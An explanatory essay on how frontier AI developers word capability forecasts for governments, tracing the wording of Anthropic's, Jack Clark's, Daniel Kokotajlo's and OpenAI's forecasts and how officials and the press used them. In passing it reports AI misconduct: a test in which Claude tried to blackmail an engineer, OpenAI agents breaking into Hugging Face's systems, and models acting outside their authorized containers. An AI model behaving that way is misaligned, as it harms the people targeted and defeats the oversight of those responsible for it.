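# How AI Developers Should Convey Probabilistic Capability Forecasts to Governments

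## What does a probability in an AI forecast mean?

A capability forecast is a statement about when AI systems will be able to do a specified thing, or how likely they are to be able to do it by some date. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, make such forecasts to governments. Some forecasts give a date, some use a probability word such as "likely" or "could", and some give a point probability, a single number with no range. For instance, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the leading AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI systems will be able to build their own successors by the end of 2028 at about 60%. How much an official should do in response to that number depends on what kind of claim it is.

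Such forecasts reach governments by several routes. Company executives testify at legislative hearings and brief officials in private, and companies answer written consultations. When the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on a planned AI strategy in February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Anthropic (2025) included a forecast date in its reply and asked for classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could share information about threats. Officials can also read public essays like Clark's, which he wrote for his newsletter's subscribers. Governments have a source of their own too, the *International AI Safety Report*, whose mandate comes from a 2023 summit of world leaders. In its summary, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that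 progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, but they attached no probability to any of the three.

### Degrees of belief

When we say a die has a one in six chance of showing a four, we can mean that about a sixth of a long series of rolls will be fours. Anyone can check this by rolling the die many times. But AI systems will start building their own successors at most once, and we can't repeat 2028 many times to count how often it happens. Philosophers have several accounts of probability, and Hajek (2011), an encyclopedia survey of them, lists the frequency and subjective accounts separately. On the subjective account, according to the university handout *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, a probability is the degree of belief of a rational agent.

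"Rational" here means only that the agent's probabilities obey the rules of probability. For example, the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%, and the chance of its happening by 2028 must be at least as high as the chance of its happening by 2027. Someone with a 60% degree of belief that an event will happen should be indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if a ball drawn blind from an urn of 60 red and 40 white balls is red.

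A probability in an AI forecast expresses how likely the forecaster thinks an event is, given the evidence they have. Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know* illustrates this with a fair coin. A questioner asks for the chance of heads, tosses the coin and covers it, asks again, then peeks and asks a third time. People answer "50–50" each time, with growing reluctance. Their first answer concerns an unpredictable future event, but once the coin has landed, their answers express only their own ignorance. The questioner, having peeked, should be at 0% or 100%. Two people can therefore hold different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken. This is one reason for officials to listen to insiders, who may have seen systems that nobody outside the company has. It is worth asking whether each forecast draws on such evidence, since Clark, for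 one, wrote that his reasoning came primarily from public information.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's degree of belief was sound. If an event forecast at 60% fails to happen, the forecaster did allow a 40% chance of that. Checking a forecaster takes many forecasts, which can be tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of fifty events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gave 60%, about thirty should happen. If only fifteen do, listeners learn to treat that forecaster's 60% as about 30%. A well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. A forecaster who knows that it rains on three days in ten, and says "30%" every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Forecasts of advanced AI have a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody has a track record of predicting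 the arrival of human-level AI, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

### The parts of a forecast

In an invented example, a developer writes to an energy ministry: "If spending on computing power keeps growing at its present rate, there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI system will be able to plan a month of repairs to the national grid without human help. We will count this as having happened if the grid operator's engineers compare twenty of the system's plans with their own and rate at least sixteen as good or better."

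The event is planning repairs unaided, the date is the end of 2029 and the probability is 40%. The opening clause sets a condition. The last sentence gives the resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened.

If the forecast said "will plan" instead of "will be able to plan", the ministry would take it to mean that within a few years the grid operator will have bought such a system, satisfied its regulator and come to rely on it. A developer who gives the original event a 40% probability ought to give this one a much lower probability. If the event stayed the same but the date moved to 2039, the ministry could reasonably leave the matter to a later budget. With no date, nobody could ever show the forecast to be wrong. Changing the probability has the most obvious effect. At 90% the ministry might rethink how many planners it trains, and at 4% it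 might only write a contingency plan.

The condition is easier to omit. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that spending keeps growing, and gives the event a 40% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 31%. A journalist who leaves out the condition and reports "40%" has copied the number correctly but overstated the developer's probability by nine percentage points. If the resolution criteria required only one of twenty plans to be acceptable, instead of sixteen, the same developer, with the same beliefs about AI, might honestly write 85%.

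Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the event is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, the median was 2116. Even different framings of the same definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, requires their analysts to be as clear as possible by addressing the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. Sarma and colleagues also recommend stating conditions, in the form "if the government does this, then the chance is that", because an official told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would raise or lower it.

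### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The chance that a fair coin will land heads is 50%. If you know nothing about the skill of two chess players, 50% is also the correct probability that a given one of them will win, leaving draws aside. More research won't improve the coin forecast, but looking up the players' ratings might move the chess forecast to 5% or 95%.

Intelligence analysts distinguish likelihood, which is how probable someone judges an event to be, from analytic confidence, which is how well the evidence and reasoning support that judgment. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser note that an analyst who puts a candidate's chances at 50% may have a rigorous study showing an even race, or may never have looked at the race. They divide confidence into three parts, which carry over easily to AI. The first is the reliability of the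 available evidence, which differs between a forecast based on measured trends and one based on a general impression. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, for example, whether well-informed colleagues would say 55% and 65% or 10% and 90%. The third is responsiveness to new information, or how far the number would probably move after further study.

How solid a probability is matters mainly when a decision can wait. In classical decision theory, someone who has to choose now, once, should care about the probability and not about how solid it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser's earlier *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) also argues that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single number. But governments can often wait. If next year's systems will probably push a 50% forecast down to 20% or up to 80%, it makes sense to take cheap, reversible steps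 now and look again in a year. If the forecast is unlikely to change, waiting gains nothing. Poor evidence does not by itself mean that waiting will help, because on some questions the evidence will stay poor until it is too late to use it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, thinks the arrival of transformative AI is such a question.

Analysts disagree about whether a forecast can combine near-certainty with low confidence. A research note from the National Intelligence University (NIU), which educates US intelligence staff, gives "almost certainly will invade" with "low confidence" as an example of nonsense. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a case that seems very similar. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that a Syrian reactor was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence because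 his agency had not found the other parts of the programme. Bush decided against a strike. The disagreement is probably about what "confidence" means. If it means how firmly a judgment would stand up to new evidence, near-certainty with low confidence makes no sense. If it means how much evidence there is about the particular case, the combination makes sense, because background knowledge alone can make someone nearly certain. A developer who writes that something will "almost certainly" happen by 2030 should therefore be able to say which kind of confidence it has.

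### Why a median date is not a prediction

Forecasters often summarize their view as a median date, the date by which they think the event has an even chance of happening. Someone whose median is 2028 thinks the event is as likely to happen by the end of that year as it is to happen later or never. She may well think it unlikely to happen in 2028 itself.

Ord uses the example of a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading advocate of the view that very capable AI will come soon. Kokotajlo has published a probability distribution, a curve that spreads his belief over all the possible years, for when AI will match the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The curve peaks in 2028, his single most likely year, yet he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves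 out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. About 23 percentage points lie between the peak and the median, spread over roughly two years, so his chance for 2030 itself must be somewhere near one in ten. He gives 28% to the current presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later.

Two forecasters could share Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and give a government quite different advice. If one put nearly all the probability between 2029 and 2031, a ministry could plan for those years. Kokotajlo's forecast is spread more widely, so a ministry that prepared only for 2030 would be unready in most of the futures he thinks possible. Ord suspects that almost everyone who hears "4 years" takes it to mean between three and five, and that people think they may start complaining once the named year arrives and nothing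 has happened. He offers no experiment to support this, though it fits how people usually talk about deadlines.

A wide distribution can also mislead. Ord expects many ministers who hear one to pick whichever date in the range suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. A workable compromise is to give the probability by each of several dates. Clark gave two such figures, 30% for 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, which leaves about 40% for later or never.

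### Three events with similar names

Forecasts of powerful AI, transformative AI and automated AI research get quoted interchangeably, and they concern different things.

In its 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic used its term "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any interface available to a person doing digital work, can reason through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. This definition covers only what a system can do, so a system could meet it before anyone outside the company that built it had used it.

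Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some forecasters take that to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord uses a looser definition, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Two forecasts that both use the term "transformative AI" may therefore be about different events.

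Automated AI research means AI systems developing their own successors without human involvement. Clark's essay describes it in two ways, at the start as a system powerful enough that it could "plausibly" build its successor, and near the end as a frontier model that can train its successor. He also expects a demonstration with a model behind the frontier within a year or two, which a careless reader might mistake for automated AI research itself. Automated AI research may well come before powerful AI. Clark argues that most progress in the field is patient engineering, so even fairly uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly.

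Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that a forecast might refer to: a capability exists, people deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. AI may not take as long, because software spreads much faster and capable AI might speed up its own deployment. Officials need to know which stage a forecast is about, because safety rules may have to be ready when the capability exists, while labour policy can often wait for signs of the later stages.

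When a forecast is retold, both its strength and the event it refers to can change. Anthropic wrote in its submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a summary on its website, it wrote "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, which turned a possibility into an expectation and shortened the window. Semafor reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, a news story on the submission, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected powerful AI to "reach consumers as early as next year". The sentence in the submission was about when such systems might first exist and did not mention consumers.

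## What have AI insiders told governments to expect?

Anthropic gave US officials a date for powerful AI several times in 2025, in slightly different words each time and never with a probability. OpenAI told the White House that year that human-level AI was approaching, but not when. Clark published his 60% estimate in May 2026. That September, Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he put the chance of a similar event at about 50%.

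### One forecast in five wordings

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House's science office ten pages of recommendations. The document contains three wordings of the company's forecast of powerful AI, in the introduction, in the passage that defines the term and in the conclusion. A summary on Anthropic's website has a fourth. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), given on 25 June at a House hearing on competition with China, has a fifth.

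| Where | Wording | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's submission, introduction | "will be built during this Administration" | No powerful AI by 20 January 2029 |
| Submission, definition | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI arriving before late 2026 |
| Submission, conclusion | "We believe" it "will be developed during this Administration" | No powerful AI by 20 January 2029 |
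| Anthropic's web summary | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | No powerful AI by about mid-2027 |
| Clark's testimony | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Nothing that an outsider could observe |

The first wording is the firmest, because President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029 and "will be built" rules out any later date. The second wording, one page on, gives an earliest date but no latest one. A forecaster could hold both views, thinking that powerful AI can't come before late 2026 and is almost sure to come by January 2029. But an official who read only the introduction would think it nearly certain within four years, while one who read only the definition would think it possible within two or three.

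"Could" commits Anthropic to very little, because it fits a 2% chance as well as a 70% chance. If powerful AI arrives in 2040, the company could still say that it could have arrived in 2027. Anthropic took a real risk of being wrong when it wrote "we expect" on its website, because that window closes within months. Clark's version is the weakest of the five, since "buildable" means only that someone could build the system, and a company able to build it might decide to wait. The two deadlines that would test these forecasts, mid-2027 and January 2029, have not yet passed.

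The definition of the forecast event also became vaguer between March and June. In the submission, Anthropic defined powerful AI by four properties. In his testimony, Clark described it as "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities" and compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. A committee member who had only the testimony had no test for whether powerful AI had arrived by the predicted date.

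Press reports, by contrast, made the forecast sound more certain. Axios reported that Anthropic expected systems that "match or exceed human intelligence by 2026 or 2027". This replaced "could" with an expectation, much as the company's own website had, and the Nobel Prize standard with a looser one. Semafor's story changed the predicted event further by describing powerful AI for consumers. Axios also reported that Amodei and Clark would meet administration officials and Republican members of Congress the following week, including the House select committee on China, where Clark later testified.

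The submission contains other forecasts, some much easier to check. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It expected dramatic advances within two to four years, especially in capabilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also asked the government to aim for 50 more gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. Anthropic gave no probability for powerful AI by 2027, though an energy official weighing that request would want to know whether it was 10% or 60%.

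Anthropic could be precise when it had measurements. In an addendum to his testimony, mostly about the Chinese company DeepSeek, Clark reported how much several systems could speed up the training of another AI model. The median speedup was about 26% for a Claude model from October 2024. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, achieved 200%, and an experienced human engineer achieved 400%. These figures were probably the document's most direct evidence on whether AI systems would soon build their successors, but Clark used them to show how far DeepSeek lagged and did not connect them to his forecast date.

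### Clark's 60%

By May 2026 Clark was forecasting a different event, automated AI research, and had started to use numbers. At the top of his essay he called it "a likely chance (60%+)" by the end of 2028. Near the end he wrote "~60%" and said that, if pushed for a 2027 probability, he would say 30%. The same week he told reporters for Axios' *Intelligence explosion* that it was "more likely than not".

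All three descriptions fit a belief of 60%, but they allow very different ranges. Somebody who is 95% sure could write "60%+", which has no upper limit, but not "~60%". "More likely than not" covers everything above 50%. The event being forecast also varied a little. In the Axios interview, Clark spoke of telling a system to make a better version of itself and having it do so completely autonomously, whereas in the essay the system only had to make a successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* dropped the plus sign, described the successor as "more powerful" and gave the second figure as "30 percent by 2027", which some readers will take to mean before 2027 begins.

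An official can learn more from Clark's two dated forecasts together than from the headline figure alone. Clark did not expect an AI system to build its successor in 2026, so his 30% for 2027 is in effect the chance that it happens by the end of that year. His 60% by the end of 2028 therefore puts another 30 percentage points in 2028. If 2027 ends and it has not happened, only the other 70% of possible futures remain, and the chance that it happens in 2028 is 0.30/0.70, or about 43%. A minister who noted "60% by the end of 2028" in May 2026 should then be working with 43% in January 2028, unless other evidence has changed in the meantime.

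The plus sign matters. If Clark meant 80%, the chance that the event happens in 2028 is 50%, or about 71% (0.50/0.70) if it has not happened by the end of 2027. The chance that it happens later or never is then 20% instead of 40%.

Clark wrote that if automated AI research has not arrived by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current technological approach, which human invention will have to overcome. The chance he implies for each year, if it has not arrived earlier, therefore rises from close to zero in 2026 to 30% in 2027 and 43% in 2028, then presumably falls. A government that hears "60% by 2028" as "2028, give or take a year" would misread the remaining 40% as a short delay.

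Clark's forecast is also hard to reconcile with one his company made earlier. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built" during the current presidential term, which ends three weeks after Clark's deadline. A system that met Anthropic's definition of powerful AI could presumably train a successor. If so, powerful AI by January 2029 should be no more likely than automated AI research by about the same date, which Clark put at around 60%. Clark was giving a personal view fourteen months later, and he or the company may have changed their minds. But "will" and "60%" lead to different plans, so an official with both documents would have reason to ask which forecast Anthropic stands behind.

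#### The evidence behind the number

Clark's evidence is strongest on engineering. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. By Clark's account, that length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing a paper's results from its code, the top score rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. On an Anthropic test of speeding up a small model's training code, Claude's average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

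The evidence is weaker for work closer to research. On PostTrainBench, in which AI systems try to improve small models by training them further, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, while versions made by human experts scored 51%. Mathematicians who tried a Google model on around 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős got 13 solutions, one of which they found interesting. Clark concluded that AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that nobody yet knew how much of the research it could automate. He gave this uncertainty as his reason for not expecting the event in 2027.

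The AI researcher Herbie Bradley, quoted in The Decoder, disagrees on this point. He expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists but not research taste, or the ability to put together a coherent long-term agenda. Clark argues that patient engineering drives most progress, so a system may not need much taste. They disagree about how much AI progress depends on rare good ideas, which none of the benchmarks in the essay measures.

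Some later evidence favours Clark. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, wrote that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a machine-checked resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. He also cited Anthropic's figure that Claude now leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Clark had warned in May that mathematics might be an unusually easy field for AI, so the Navier–Stokes result is relevant to his doubt about creativity but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's figure is about AI research itself, but leading a quarter of the work is some way short of doing all of it without humans.

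Clark arrived at 60% by judging the trends in these results rather than by calculation. Because he relied mostly on public material, a government agency with a few capable analysts could review the same evidence and make its own estimate. The public material includes results Anthropic chose to publish about its own models, such as the 52-fold speedup. Clark's position at the company may have given him a better sense of what the results mean, but an official should not treat his 60% as a hint about a secret system.

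### Kokotajlo's 50%

The Senate subcommittee's hearing on 30 September 2026 was about attacks by AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Rogue AI* (2026), the hearing's official page from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, lists among the witnesses the heads of METR and of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Kokotajlo, who now leads a small research non-profit, was the witness who had worked on forecasting at a frontier developer.

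In his spoken statement in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that AI systems already write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. He said these companies were starting to train AI to do "the whole research process, not just the coding". He could not tell when they would succeed, though his team considered any year from now on possible. He estimated an "about 50% chance by end of 2028" and presented this as a personal guess, which gave senators some indication of his analytic confidence. He gave only one date, so they could not do the calculation that works for Clark's forecast.

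Clark's probability is ten points higher than Kokotajlo's, but the events they forecast differ too much for that gap to show that Clark is more confident. Suppose a frontier model trains a slightly better successor without help, by applying known training methods at a larger scale, while human researchers at the same company still decide which new ideas to pursue. That would satisfy Clark's closing definition, a frontier model that can autonomously train its successor, but not Kokotajlo's, because people would still be doing part of the research. Conversely, Kokotajlo compared the humans in an automated company to a board of directors whose employees are all AIs. If those directors still had to approve each training run, his event would have happened, but it is doubtful whether Clark's opening phrase, "no-human-involved", would apply.

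Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, has proposed a more precise definition. Full automation has arrived if firing the leading AI company's entire technical staff would slow its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, admits that the threshold is arbitrary. She separates this milestone from a much earlier one, adequacy, when AI can just barely make progress without any people. A model that trains a successor slowly and expensively might reach adequacy but fall far short of the 25% test. She warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Clark's 60% and Kokotajlo's 50% could therefore come from identical views about AI, and people with quite different views could report the same number.

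Kokotajlo's own estimates are hard to reconcile. Two months after the hearing, he debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil on a podcast. The host, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarized their main disagreement as the chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. An intelligence explosion in this sense means AI improving itself very fast, which requires more than automated research. Its probability should therefore be no higher than the "about 50%" he gave senators. Perhaps Kokotajlo had raised his estimate by November, or he thinks one event would follow almost immediately from the other, or Patel was rounding.

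Patel also wrote that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence "next year", meaning 2027. That is an odd summary of Kokotajlo's 50% by the end of 2028, unless 2027 is his single most likely year. *AI 2027* caused similar confusion. Seven months after publishing it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat longer.

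In his Senate statement, Kokotajlo recommended that the government intervene to slow the race. He suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%, which he said would significantly slow the automation of research. He did not say what his 50% forecast would become if they did. That estimate would have been more useful to the senators than a more precise version of the 50%, because a drop to 15% would be a much stronger reason to adopt the policy than a drop to 45%.

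### Forecasts without a date or a number

OpenAI answered the same White House request a week after Anthropic. In the covering letter, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the American AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI)", a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. The only future date in the letter is 2030, the year by which he wrote that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States. A hurried reader could easily mistake that date for OpenAI's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

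Lehane offered trends instead of dates. The cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every twelve months, he wrote, and the time it takes a computer to beat humans on a new benchmark has fallen from twenty years to five and then to one or two. He saw no reason for these advances to stop in the near future. This is a forecast of a kind, and officials can check part of it, since it implies that the cost will fall a hundredfold in two years. But they can't use it to estimate when AGI will arrive, because Lehane did not say what price or which benchmarks would amount to AGI.

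OpenAI did have a dated target. In his May essay, Clark quoted its plan to build an "automated AI research intern by September of 2026". But a company can sensibly set a target that it thinks it has a 50% chance of missing, so readers can't treat this one as a forecast without knowing how likely OpenAI thought it was to succeed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to the September hearing, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The probability senators heard for the automation of research at OpenAI and its rivals came instead from a former OpenAI employee, who told them he had resigned partly so that he could speak more freely. A former insider's knowledge of a company's unreleased systems goes out of date quickly.

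Google DeepMind's clearest dated prediction appeared in the press. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, citing Bloomberg, the technology newsletter Big Technology and the *Wall Street Journal*. Officials can read those interviews, but remarks to journalists usually come without a definition or a probability, and officials aren't there to ask for one.

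The most recent statements from Anthropic's leaders are, if anything, less specific than the 2025 submission. In September 2026 Amodei argued for slowing down, saying that if this bought "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). His argument only makes sense if he thinks those levels are close, but he doesn't give a date for them in this statement. An extra year or two would matter differently to a government if models were otherwise going to reach those levels in 2027 than if they were going to reach them in 2035.

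In October Clark lectured to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He wanted them to expect significant, rapid change. Clark (2026) introduced the text, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, by writing that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", a term for a period of technological change too fast to predict. He also cited an internal projection in which US economic output could approach $44 trillion by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026). Sixteen months earlier he had told members of Congress that powerful AI "could be buildable" by about now.

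## How have officials acted on insiders' forecasts?

The House committee members who heard Clark's date in June 2025 mostly asked him about other things, such as chip smuggling, immigration and jobs. One member, though, noted that companies' safety testing with the federal standards agency was voluntary and asked whether there should be some minimum of outside verification. Clark thought it too early to decide, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. When the member asked how soon that should happen, Clark used his forecast to set a deadline, saying ideally within a year, since "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027". His opening statement had said only that it "could be buildable", a hedge he dropped when answering this practical question. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the AI blogger thezvi, transcribes the exchange from video.

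Other members responded more to what AI systems had already done than to when better ones might arrive. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. After Clark answered, Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Those requirements would apply whenever AGI arrived, so they didn't depend on Clark's date. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, given that some of its staff had worked for the Biden administration and for Open Philanthropy. Her suspicion was political, but by the autumn of 2026 such suspicions were mostly about money.

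### A plan without a date

Four weeks after the hearing, the White House published its AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Its recommendations give no date for powerful AI or anything like it. The closest the plan comes to a forecast is a statement that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It also argues that slow adoption by large organisations is holding AI back more than any shortage of capable models, which would be a reason to act even if AI never improved again. For the electricity grid, it recommends keeping existing power plants open, upgrading lines and connecting new sources faster. Anthropic had asked for 50 gigawatts by 2027, and Clark had repeated the request at the hearing, but the plan sets neither a figure nor a year. On jobs, it allows for uncertainty about how far AI will advance and asks for "scenario planning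 for a range of potential AI impact levels".

Anthropic wrote on the day of publication that many of the recommendations reflected its March submission, citing faster permits for data centres and power, wider use of AI in federal agencies, simpler procurement and government testing of models for national security risks. This overlap doesn't show that the forecast persuaded anyone. The administration had already set up an energy council and changed environmental rules, and a government that simply wanted American companies to outbuild Chinese ones would have made much the same recommendations.

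Chip exports are a better test of the forecast's influence, because there it conflicted with the administration's other aims. Anthropic wanted to keep Nvidia's H20 chips out of China. If powerful AI might exist by early 2027, the chips that Chinese companies could buy in 2025 and 2026 would presumably matter a great deal. But the administration had just reversed its position and decided to allow the sales. Anthropic also regretted that the plan did not go further in requiring developers to publish their safety testing. In the same statement, the company made its own forecast vaguer, writing that powerful AI systems would come "in the coming years".

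In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used a forecast date to argue for an EU budget that could change course quickly. She told the EU's annual budget conference that when the Union negotiated its current seven-year budget, people had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that the Commission now expected this in 2026. Her argument depended little on the exact year. Scientists later asked her to retract the remark, objecting that it rested on statements by technology executives.

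American politicians have occasionally repeated an insider's figure too. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that in early June 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont cited Amodei's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Sanders kept the "could", the share of jobs and the five-year timeframe, but neither man said how likely a loss of that size was.

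### The summer of 2026

In August 2026, a month before the warnings that made headlines, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause in AI development. He cited an earlier promise by OpenAI and recent events rather than a forecast. OpenAI had once promised to "halt further development" if its systems reached a "critical" threshold before strong safeguards were in place, and Sanders told the companies, "That moment is here." Common Dreams reported that the letter also mentioned a new study in *Science*, in which researchers had used AI to create viruses, and OpenAI's loss of control over a model a few weeks earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) reported on 10 August that Sanders and his colleagues would introduce legislation if the companies did nothing.

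That same day Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, asked Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. After Anthropic replied, Casar (2026) complained to Amodei on 2 September that the company had withheld the logs he wanted and had not told him how often its models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year. In the first week of September, he and Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators.

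### One number and what became of it

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September after four months at the company and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives voiced fears in private that they softened for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of the chance as ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, another researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees tended to be the most worried. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed all three statements, of which only Hubinger's contained a number.

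Hubinger's number has no upper limit, like Clark's "60%+". It covers the period to September 2036, while Coxon's warning was about "the end of the decade", around 2030. VandeHei and Allen wrote that all three had warned of destruction "this decade", which shortened Hubinger's period by about six years. A later Axios story changed Coxon's date to "the next decade".

Hubinger was also forecasting a harm rather than a capability, and a government can't derive one forecast from the other. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance of AI capable of killing everyone within ten years, and a 12.5% chance that it does so if it exists. Another person puts those chances at 20% and 50%. Both arrive at a 10% chance of extinction. But the first should tell officials to expect such systems and prepare for them, while the second thinks they probably won't arrive within ten years and would gain more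 from a policy that stops anyone building one. Hubinger didn't say which view was closer to his own.

Journalists reported Hubinger's number with varying accuracy. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quoted it exactly, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) put it in the headline. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) rounded it to 10% and added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that wasn't in Hubinger's post. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reduced it to a "non-zero chance", a phrase that would also fit a one-in-a-million chance. It then listed other people's estimates of catastrophe, from 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher) to 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called all such figures a wild guess).

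Lawmakers responded to the warnings, but none of those quoted in the reports cited here mentioned 10%, or any other probability. Reuters quoted Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, saying that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of the House. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". Sanders wrote that the people building AI admitted it could threaten humanity's future. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members calling for urgent action and described their proposals, including a compulsory "kill switch" and a bipartisan select committee. None of the proposals depended on a probability either. For example, a kill switch that works would be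 as good an idea if the risk were 3% as if it were 30%.

A senior Democrat on a House committee, who spoke anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee, partly because it would spare their staff from having to learn much about AI. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned to use some of them for a bill about data centres.

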